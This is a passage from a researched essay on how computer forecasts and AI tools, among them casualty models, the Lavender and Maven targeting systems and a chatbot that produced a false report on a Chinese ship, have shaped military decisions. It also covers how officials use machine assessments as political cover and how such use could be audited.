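These forecasts weakened the case for war. They became a political issue for President George H. W. Bush and, according to the Dupuy Institute, influenced military decisions. In January 1991 the Senate authorised force by 52 votes to 47. Nobody knows how many senators the casualty figures swayed, but with a margin of five votes, pessimistic computer forecasts could have come close to preventing the war.

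In the bargaining model, overestimating losses should make peace more likely, but only if the two governments still roughly agree on what each will concede. Newspapers published these forecasts, so Iraqi officials could read them. If they concluded that the Americans would give way rather than lose thousands of soldiers, the overestimates may have encouraged Iraq to hold out.

The forecasts may also have changed the outcome they predicted. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before it sent in ground troops. If fear of losses persuaded commanders to bomb for longer, the pessimistic models helped to save lives, and their forecasts turned out too high partly for that reason.

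Their failure also made analysts warier. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Brookings noted that analysts were more reluctant to estimate casualties than they had been in 1990. The public therefore had fewer casualty estimates, while the better-known dispute over intelligence was about Iraq's weapons.

### Warnings that people overruled

On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, falsely reported a Soviet missile attack because a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live system. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way, according to Robert Gates's account, quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews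 boarded their planes. Satellites had detected no missiles after six minutes, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports, and leaders decided against retaliation.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. During the 1979 false alarm, the Americans had a second source to check, and Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that did not depend on the satellite system. A leader reading a forecast of how an invasion will go may have no second source and no independent reason to doubt the forecast.

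The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 appeared earlier as a case of a crew wrongly trusting its own judgement over the ship's combat system. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, investigators concluded that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had misread the system's data and mistaken a slow, climbing airliner for a fast, descending fighter. The crew killed all 290 people on board. At least one other American ship nearby had the same data and read it correctly.

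So the crew believed the machine supported them, but it may also have helped to confuse them. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the computer-assigned track numbers of the airliner and another aircraft were swapped. If they were, someone asking about one plane could have received the other's altitude. Designers who count only accepted and rejected advice would miss this type of error.

### What six cases can support

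Each of these cases became famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. A cabinet that stayed at peace because of an estimate would have left much less of a record. Even if the six cases had been a random sample and had all pointed the same way, the true share of cases pointing that way could still be as low as 54 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The six cases can refute sweeping claims. The 1979 case shows that officials don't always follow computers, and the 1991 case shows that a pessimistic model doesn't always prevent a war. But in none of the cases did a government attack because a computer model predicted victory, which is the danger that false corroboration would create. In the closest case, RYaN, the government feared being attacked.

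The systems also differ from machine learning. People chose RYaN's factors and weights largely from memories of an earlier war, and there had been no surprise nuclear attacks to check them against. A learning system would estimate its weights from examples, but it would also have no such attacks to learn from. Its developers would have to use exercises, simulations or expert opinion instead, and the experts' fears could enter the model that way.

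Older models were easier to question in one respect. Epstein could say which assumption had failed because his model described the fighting in explicit quantities. A neural network trained on past battles may contain nothing that corresponds to the enemy's will to fight, so its users would struggle to find a mistaken assumption about it.

Leaders can also consult computers more easily now. About 200 people kept the Soviet score up to date, and a handful of leaders received it once a month. Ministers today can ask a chatbot a question and rephrase it until they like the answer.

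Newer software could remove some of the old incentives. A program that analyzes satellite images could check whether a hamlet's market was busy without relying on the officer whose reputation depended on the answer, but it couldn't determine whether the people there would warn a patrol about an ambush.

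## Reported use in the wars and crises of 2023 to 2026

Armed forces already use machine learning to search satellite images, intercepted calls and shipping records. In 2026 a chatbot's mistake reportedly brought American troops close to boarding a Chinese ship. Governments keep most details secret, so only a few of the known facts come from official statements. Most come from soldiers and officials who speak to journalists anonymously, or from leaked accounts of official investigations. None of this evidence shows that an AI assessment led a government to start a war.

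### Proposing targets in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In late 2023, it said on its website that the Gospel automatically extracted intelligence and passed recommendations to army researchers. The aim was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

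A match is independent support only if the researcher identifies the target before seeing the machine's answer. The army's statement left this open.

Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli army until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to find about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new system produced 100 in a day. Unless the army added reviewers at the same rate, each target would get much less attention.

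The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that a second Israeli system, Lavender, rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it although a check of a sample had found that about one in ten of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

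The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers in a hurry may skip an examination that the rules require.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking that a target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The army could settle much of the argument by publishing how often reviewers rejected a name and how often those rejections were correct.

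Abraham returned to the subject with Rachel Szor in a 2026 documentary, *NAZA*. According to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026), 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers describe in the film how the army used phone surveillance and AI to identify targets, and accepted large numbers of civilian deaths in each strike. The Israeli government and army reject the accusations, and the army says it is considering legal action. The film has four times as many witnesses as Abraham's earlier article, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Abraham worked on both and some witnesses may appear in both.

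### Maven and the war against Iran

The software company Palantir builds the best-known American system, the Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to find vehicles and people in drone video. It now puts satellite images and other sensor data on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff pass them to a commander for approval.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed in 2024 that it used this kind of software. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. The same article included rare accuracy figures. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, but Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. These figures are probably out of date, because developers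 have had more than two years to improve the software. Maven's drop in accuracy in snow is an example of distribution shift, and soldiers could notice it only because they already knew which objects were tanks.

Officials have given less detail about the war against Iran that began in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised that the military was using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. He didn't name a system or a task in that statement. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets in a month with help from AI software. Outsiders can't tell how many of those targets Maven proposed, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or how many were wrong.

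Language models may also have played a role. An expert who spoke to Euronews (2026) expected the United States to keep using Anthropic's model Claude, or another chatbot, in its operations, citing Venezuela and Iran. This is an outsider's view and weaker evidence than a statement from the military. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company. Several of its competitors have since made agreements with the Defense Department.

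### The school at Minab

In February 2026 an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Business Today reports that it killed more than 150 people, including over 120 children. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, puts the death toll at nearly 200.

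According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Business Today, Pentagon investigators found that an analyst had recorded in a digital tool, years before the strike, that a school was using the former naval facility. Nobody had connected that tool to the main target database, so the warning went no further. According to Report, CNN reported that American commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that early findings pointed to old information in the target list.

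Both accounts attribute the strike to outdated data, but they describe different mistakes. In Bloomberg's version, the people choosing targets apparently never saw the warning, and connecting two databases might have prevented the strike. In CNN's version, commanders received a warning and went ahead, which better software would not have fixed. Both accounts could be true if there was more than one warning.

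The military has not disclosed what part AI played, if any. Three Democratic senators referred in September to public reports that an "AI-targeting platform" had relied on outdated map data at Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish this. An old map could lead a human planner, as well as a targeting system, to mistake a school for a naval base.

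### The Chinese ship

The reported case closest to a decision to start a war happened in spring 2026, during the fighting with Iran. CNN made it public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes the events in detail.

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
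2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI a second time to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
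5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, more experienced analysts caught the mistake. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* shows that the claims differ in how many people support them.

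| Claim | Support in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Aircraft were already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one | CNN could not find out |

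Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. According to Infobae, an unnamed defence official later told the news agency Europa Press that the military was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but would not discuss specific reports or alleged plans. China had not commented either. Many outlets have since repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's sources and add no independent confirmation.

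The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Someone who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from. Once the analyst had put the answer into the standard format, it looked like the documents commanders are used to trusting, although reformatting it added no evidence. An officer who already had doubts about the ship could have taken the report as separate confirmation, even if the report and those doubts came from the same manifest.

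Analysts made a very similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the ship waited at sea for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. Nobody knows whether analysts make this kind of mistake more or less often with a chatbot. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and the chatbot probably did shorten the time between a wrong idea and a finished report.

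The *Yinhe* affair also makes it less certain that the 2026 report "almost started a war." That phrase is one unnamed person's judgment, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. Still, a boarding by armed troops during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, because a shot could have killed someone on either side.

China would have found it hard to correct the mistake from outside. Its government could find out what the ship was carrying, but the Americans would have had little reason to believe a denial, as in Fearon's account of private information. The Americans could not easily have shown China the intercepted messages without revealing how they had obtained them.

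### Asking for evidence that fits

The available accounts don't include the analyst's question to the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the wording was neutral. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist who used to advise US Central Command on AI, has warned about asking a system for evidence that supports a suspicion. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous even when the system makes nothing up.

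Suppose a government has 200 pieces of information about every ship it watches. Each piece has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious if the ship is innocent and a 10 percent chance if it is smuggling, so an innocent ship has about 10 suspicious facts and a smuggler about 20. An analyst who suspects a ship asks the system for five suspicious facts. If the pieces are independent, the system can find five for about 97 percent of innocent ships and practically every smuggler. If one ship in 100 is smuggling, the chance that this one is remains about 1 percent, even though the analyst now has five true and worrying facts about it.

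The analyst would learn much more by asking how many of the 200 pieces in the file look suspicious. If the system found 20, the chance of smuggling would rise from 1 percent to about 39 percent. If it found ten, the chance would fall to less than a tenth of 1 percent. The analyst could also ask for five suspicious facts about a ship that nobody suspects, and would nearly always get them.

The same thing could happen before a war. Every army has deserters, broken vehicles and officers who complain, so a staff that looks for signs that the enemy is weak will find some. A system that searches millions of documents will find more than a human could, and the longer list will seem more convincing. To learn whether the enemy is weak, the staff would have to check how common the same signs were in armies that fought well.

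### A fast rollout with few common rules

The number of people who can ask a machine such questions has grown quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that ran on unclassified, publicly or commercially available data. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, recommended treating such tools like a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful but also makes things up.

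Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 went much further. The memo announcing it ordered the department to give leading AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Even one serious undetected error per million prompts would mean tens of errors.

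Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions. Ynetnews reports that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. One source said the ship case was not the only such error. Veteran intelligence officials said AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily. Those are impressions, and age may not be the cause, since the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment resisted wrong advice better than civilians of similar age.

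The three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and Minab. They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024 to govern AI in national security. A framework that accompanied the memorandum barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. This rule might not have covered the ship report, because the chatbot had drawn on genuine intercepts. But with such a warning, commanders would have known immediately about the chatbot's role, which officials discovered only after aircraft were in the air.

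The senators asked for a stricter standard, that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet it, just as none could promise reports free of human error. A rule requiring each claim to link to its source document would be easier to enforce, and it would have let any reader of the ship report check the manifest.

In May 2025 Hegseth also cut about half of the 94 staff at the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of major weapons.

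### From the battlefield to the decision to fight

None of the reports on Maven, military chatbots and the Chinese ship describes an AI assessment playing a part in the American and Israeli decision to attack Iran, or in any other decision to start a war. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments keep records of such decisions secret for decades. The US review of the Soviet war scare, for example, stayed secret for 25 years. The public record also mostly covers two countries. Experts told Euronews that no public information suggested that China had integrated AI into its military, which is more likely to reflect secrecy than a lack of interest.

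Evidence from targeting is only an indirect guide to how AI would affect a decision on war, because targeting systems handle many similar cases and decisions on war are rare. A targeting officer may also have only seconds for each case and a quota to meet, while a cabinet considering an invasion often has weeks and can consult generals and ambassadors. The cabinet could therefore catch mistakes that the officer would miss, but its members would know much less about where each claim came from.

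The ship case bears more directly on the decision to use force. The United States was at war with Iran but at peace with China, and boarding a Chinese ship would have meant using force against China. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the president or his cabinet knew about the plan. If they didn't, a chatbot's mistake could have started a confrontation between nuclear powers without either government having decided on one. The commanders believed they were acting on an ordinary intelligence report, so a war could start this way even if no leader consulted or trusted AI.

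A false claim could reach a cabinet in the same way. Intelligence staff combine many reports into a short summary for ministers, who would have no reason to suspect that a chatbot had written one line of it. Even a minister who is sceptical of AI might then rely on it unknowingly.

Successful use of AI in one war could also contribute to the inflated beliefs about military AI that Weisiger warned about, though no published evidence shows that this has happened since 2023.

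The errors that become public are probably not typical. Officials caught the error about the ship because they checked the underlying intelligence before anyone boarded. If the report had instead predicted that an enemy's army would collapse within a week, they would have had no record, such as a cargo list, to check it against.

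## Machine assessments as political cover inside governments

The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship apparently believed the chatbot, but a machine's assessment could help to start a war even if nobody in the government believed it. Officials often need a public reason for something they already want to do, and a favourable score can serve as that reason whether or not it is accurate. Political cover means using an assessment to justify a decision made on other grounds or to shift the blame for it.

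### Why a number that nobody believes can matter

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison describes government decisions as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different posts and aims. They bargain with assets such as expertise, access to the president and control of information. A favourable assessment is another such asset, and it strengthens whoever commissioned it. Allison's critics objected that presidents choose their advisers and can overrule them, so the bargaining matters less than he thought. But even a dominant president usually needs the support of a cabinet and a legislature.

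Suppose an adviser thinks an invasion has a 40 percent chance of success. Opposing her leader would certainly damage her career, which she counts as a harm of 4. If she backs the plan and it fails, she counts the blame as a harm of 10. The expected harm from backing it is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she opposes it. Then the ministry's AI system rates the plan's chance of success at 65 percent. She doesn't believe the rating, but if the war goes badly she can say that she followed the best analysis available, and she expects this to halve the blame. The expected harm from backing the plan falls to 3, so she backs it, though she still thinks the invasion will probably fail.

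The numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether people would blame her less. A legislator who fears looking weak could reason the same way.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter explains why officials under pressure rely on numbers. He compares French state engineers, who had enough prestige to rely on their own judgment, with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's projects, and it responded with increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". If he is right, a government facing a suspicious parliament has more use for a machine's score than a government that everybody trusts.

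### Choosing the model and its settings

Governments are likely to have several machine assessments to choose from. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which guard their independence and see the others as rivals. They expect these organisations, and even groups within them, to develop their own AI systems, so a president considering using nuclear weapons might receive competing assessments. A single merged assessment might contain only what all the systems had in common.

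An official who can choose which assessment to circulate can easily get a favourable one. Suppose the evidence justifies a 50 percent chance of victory, and each model's estimate differs from that by a random error with a standard deviation of ten points. The official can consult several models and pass on the highest estimate, which will probably be above 50 percent.

| Models consulted | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one model says 60 percent or more |
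|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 16 percent |
| 5 | 62 percent | 58 percent |
| 20 | 69 percent | 97 percent |

Real models learn from much of the same data, so their errors would be more alike and an office would gain less by shopping around among them. An office with only one model can rerun it and pick the result it likes best. Neither practice requires anyone to falsify an estimate.

Officials can also change the assumptions behind a forecast. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could write software to shoot down missiles without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. A forecast of an invasion needs similar assumptions, such as how long the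 defenders will fight. Since nobody can measure that beforehand, a staff can defend a wide range of values and choose the one that suits its plan.

A single label can rule out a military option. According to Allison, air force planners in 1962 classified the Soviet missiles in Cuba as mobile, and so could not promise President Kennedy that an air strike would hit them all. Civilian analysts later worked out that moving the missiles would take days. The planners seem to have made an honest mistake, but someone who wanted to prevent an air strike could have chosen the same label deliberately.

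Much of this power would lie with the people who connect a system's developers with its users, whom Dennis Müller and colleagues call "integrators" in an article that Erskine and Miller introduce. An integrator who turns a minister's question into settings may be the only person who understands both the question and the software.

US Army and Marine Corps plans set out "decision points", moments when commanders expect to have to make a choice, and often list in advance which action fits which events. An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a system built into such a process shapes the result before anyone formally decides. If a system recommends a strike whenever the estimated chance of an enemy attack passes 60 percent, the official who chose 60 rather than 80 has influenced the decision, even if they are absent when it is made.

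### The enemy count of 1967

In 1967 the US military command in Saigon and the CIA disagreed about how many people were fighting for the communist side in South Vietnam. The number mattered because American strategy depended on wearing the enemy down. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had read captured documents that listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia members in Binh Dinh province, where the command listed fewer than 5,000. Adams came to believe that the official total for South Vietnam, a little under 300,000, was about half the real figure.

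Much of the dispute was about whether to count village militias, and both sides had reasonable positions. The command's officers argued that these groups included many old people and women, had few weapons and could not mount attacks. Adams replied that they laid mines and booby traps, which caused many American casualties.

But the command also had a political reason for leaving the militias out. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, its deputy commander, warned in a cable that it had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would seize on a total above 400,000. The CIA's leaders eventually gave way. In November the agencies agreed on an estimate that put the enemy's military forces at 223,000 to 248,000 and gave no current figure for the militias.

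Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders put pressure on intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and an important group at home could still obstruct it. In 1964 the Johnson administration could ignore the CIA's doubts about its reasons for fighting in Vietnam. By 1967 the war had many critics, and the administration needed the agency's public agreement. Rovner's theory suggests that leaders would most want a machine's endorsement when opposition to a war is strong, and might ignore the machine at other times.

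A machine could have done much of Adams's work faster, since he searched the captured documents largely by hand, but it might also have done it worse. A program trained on the command's earlier lists would have repeated their figure of fewer than 5,000 irregular fighters in Binh Dinh. Even a program that read every document perfectly could not have settled whether a villager who plants a mine at night counts as a soldier.

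The command would probably have run the system, as it ran the Hamlet Evaluation System, and written its list of categories. A CIA analyst with access could then have added the militias and within minutes shown the difference. But the officials who negotiated the November figure already knew what they had left out, so this demonstration would have helped only if someone outside the negotiations, such as a congressional committee, had seen it.

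### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise force, American agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons that recorded their disagreements. They had worked on it for less than three weeks. Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and the Energy Department's experts thought the aluminium tubes that Friedman discussed were probably for rockets.

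The public version mentioned disagreement about the tubes but didn't name the agencies that disagreed. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge" from several conclusions, which made opinions look like facts, as the Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 2004. Members of Congress could read the classified text, but The Washington Post reported that year that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary.

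British caveats disappeared in a similar way. In March 2002 the committee that assesses intelligence for the prime minister called the evidence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments "with a certainty that was not justified".

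It is less clear whether politicians changed what the analysts believed. The Senate committee and a presidential commission found no analysts who had altered their judgments under pressure. Jervis, who studied the episode, thought "confirmation bias was rampant", meaning analysts favoured evidence that fitted what they already expected. Rovner gives more weight to pressure from the White House. The two explanations are compatible, since analysts could have been sincerely wrong while politicians removed the remaining doubts.

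The Pentagon's Office of Special Plans also produced its own, rival analysis of raw intelligence. Douglas Feith, who was in charge of the office, said it was "healthy to criticize the CIA's intelligence". Senator Carl Levin accused the office of producing "alternative intelligence" to support a policy the administration had already chosen. Officials who disliked one agency's conclusions could turn to another's, and they might do the same with rival AI models.

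A well-designed system could have corrected one serious error. American files contained nearly 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up claims about mobile biological-weapons factories. A program that only counted reports would have treated these as overwhelming evidence, but grouping them by source would have shown that they all came from one man, whom American officers had barely met. Software could detect this kind of false corroboration if the files recorded where each claim came from.

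Software would have added less on the tubes. It could have shown that their dimensions matched those of an Iraqi rocket, but the Energy Department's experts had already pointed that out.

A probability might have been harder to water down than a sentence. If a system had put the chance of an active nuclear programme at 60 percent, the editors of the public version could only have printed the figure or left it out, whereas the phrase "most agencies" gave them more room. The minutes of a Downing Street meeting in July 2002 record the head of MI6, back from Washington, as saying that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". If his impression was correct, officials would probably have left a doubtful machine assessment in the classified text with the other dissents and quoted a confident one in speeches.

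### Groupthink and competition

Yee-Kuang Heng, whose work Erskine and Miller also introduce, worries that governments could develop an AI version of groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts and agree. Members would trust a machine's recommendation too much and stop questioning it. He wants governments to train officials, encourage them to challenge the output and make sure, through how government is organised, that those challenges reach top leaders.

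These measures work best for officials who are sincerely mistaken. They would have less effect on the adviser who backs the invasion at 40 percent, because she already doubts the system's rating and further training would only make her more certain that it was wrong.

Heng also recommends competition between estimates. He cites Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed the CIA's assessments of Soviet military power in 1976, after which the agency revised those assessments. Rovner considers the same episode a case of politicisation. President Ford was under attack from conservatives who thought him soft on the Soviet Union, and many of the panel's claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated. A second model could likewise expose a slanted assessment, or it could give people who disliked the first assessment one that better suited their purposes. The outcome depends largely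 on who chooses the second model's builders and whether the first team can reply.

### Who gets the blame

Political cover protects a leader only if people accept it. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone avoids responsibility for a decision by bringing in another process, describing it as neutral or reliable, and so hiding her own part in the decision. A minister launders her agency if she picks the inputs and then announces that "the system assessed the threat as imminent", but not if she follows sound advice and openly says that the decision was hers, even if the advice proves wrong.

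Three survey experiments by Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, suggest that the public does shift some blame. The experiments used a representative sample of Americans and varied how much of a military task a machine performed instead of a human. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less if the machine had more autonomy. They also trusted the operator less as a person, while their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed. The experiments also covered support for using force, but the published abstract reports findings only on trust and blame.

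Results for drone operators may not apply to heads of government, because voters may expect an operator to follow the equipment and a prime minister to question it. Greater autonomy also took part of the task away from the operator, whereas a decision-support system leaves the whole decision with the leader. Respondents might therefore blame a leader who took a machine's advice almost as much as one who had no such advice.

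An economic experiment comes closer to a leader's position. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let a participant either divide money among a group or hand the choice to someone else. The losers could then pay to reduce other participants' earnings. If the substitute had chosen an unfair division, they mostly punished the substitute and punished the person who had handed over the choice only lightly. But the substitute was a person who could be punished, and participants handed over the choice instead of asking for advice.

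In a brief in Erskine's policy report, the lawyer Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error. A government that blamed its software for a mistaken attack could therefore anger its adversary, even if the explanation calmed its own voters.

Scholars disagree about how hard it is to assign responsibility when a machine has advised on a war. Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, sees a responsibility gap because a machine can't be a moral agent and its output has too many contributors for any individual to be clearly at fault. She proposes an AI oversight body that would let designated people take responsibility. This would make the advice harder to disown, though a minister could also cite the body's approval of the system as cover.

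*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a carefully designed AI system is part of an organisation's structure and leaves moral responsibility with the officials who use it. This keeps a bureaucracy legitimate if those officials all answer to elected politicians. That is a weak safeguard against political cover, because elected politicians may be the ones who want that cover.

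### What the records would show

Historians can explain the 1967 count partly because Abrams wrote down his reason. If the command had used software, someone might have excluded the militias by unticking a box, without having to give a reason. In Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, Sarah Logan argues that AI doesn't produce the kind of documents people rely on to hold a bureaucracy to account. As an alternative, she points to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which used new forms of evidence to assign responsibility without complete certainty or a full set of official papers. Such courts usually act after the killing, so they can punish leaders but do little to inform a vote on war.

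Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis, in another article from the collection, fear that states will lose their ability to learn from past wars. A state learns, in their sense, when it reviews a decision and then changes its procedures, as Britain tried to do after Iraq. They expect AI to obstruct this in four ways:

- New systems disrupt established lines of advice.
- Officials can't reconstruct how a model reached its output.
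- Procedures come to leave less time for checking it.
- Models trained on past data favour what the state has done before.

This argument is about future institutions and is presented as a provocation. States also learn slowly without AI. The Chilcot report, for example, came out thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq.

Machine assessments could also make manipulation easier to expose. Investigators can't know for certain what an analyst in 2002 would have concluded without the defector's reports, but they can remove such reports from a model's inputs and run it again. Fixed rules can also restrain the officials who adopted them to protect themselves. The Corps of Engineers sometimes had to reject projects because its own calculations were unfavorable.

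For this to work, the government would have to keep the exact model version, inputs and settings, which is difficult if it rents a commercial model that the developer keeps updating. Deeks recommends that defence ministries write contracts that let them see a system's training data, training process and limitations, and that they review errors openly afterwards. Khachatryan, writing about attacks during a war, calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. Such records would help here too, especially if they included the runs that nobody circulated. An auditor who saw that twenty runs averaged 50 percent, and that a briefing quoted only the run that gave 69 percent, would have good evidence of selective reporting.

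A careful staff could avoid leaving that evidence by experimenting on a separate computer and running only the chosen settings on the official one, so that the log would show a single run. An auditor with a working copy of the model could still vary the assumption about how long the defenders will fight and see whether the favourable result survived, which makes a working copy more useful for this purpose than a complete log.

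She would also need independence from the people who commissioned the assessment, permission to read secret inputs, and enough time before the decision. In 2002 most members of Congress didn't read the dissents, though they had access to them, and being able to rerun a model would likewise help legislators only if they did so.

A complete record of an AI system's inputs and outputs would show what the system advised, but it would omit some of the most revealing evidence about a decision to go to war. In July 2002, eight months before the invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair wrote to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Such a record would not have included that note, which the Chilcot inquiry published in 2016.

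## Trials of AI as a check on human bias

AI software can give a minister a score that supports the decision she prefers, but it could also help her notice what her staff have overlooked. Researchers have started to test whether AI systems improve people's judgment in this second way. None of the participants was deciding whether to start a war, and most were choosing between job candidates or forecasting things like exchange rates.

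### What a corrective system could do

A corrective system would leave the decision to the government and check the reasoning behind it. It could do at least six things, each aimed at a known error.

| What the system does | Error it addresses | Example before an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies base rates | Planning fallacy | Reports how long comparable campaigns lasted |
| Generates rival hypotheses | Lean towards yes | Lists reasons other than an attack for moving tanks to a border |
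| Argues the adversary's view | Reading hostile intent into a rival's actions | Explains a mobilisation as a response to one's own exercise |
| Searches for disconfirming evidence | Confirmation bias | Looks for enemy units that are well supplied and willing to fight |
| Scores past judgments | Overconfidence that lasts because feedback is scarce | Reports how often the staff's "very likely" came true |
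| Flags overstated certainty | Illusion of validity | Marks a firm conclusion that depends on a single source |

Analysts can do all this by hand, and intelligence agencies have long asked them to do so with set procedures called structured analytic techniques. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed the best known of these, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. In it, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

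Agencies taught such techniques for years with little evidence that they worked. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 analysts a set of hypotheses and asked for the probability of each. Half had just learned Heuer's method and used it. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61 percent. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that Heuer's method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work.

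Whether AI would improve these techniques depends on why they perform poorly. Software that completes the grid would help if analysts skip steps because the work is tedious, but if the grid is a poor way to weigh evidence, the software would speed up the work without improving the analysis.

### Forecasters with an assistant

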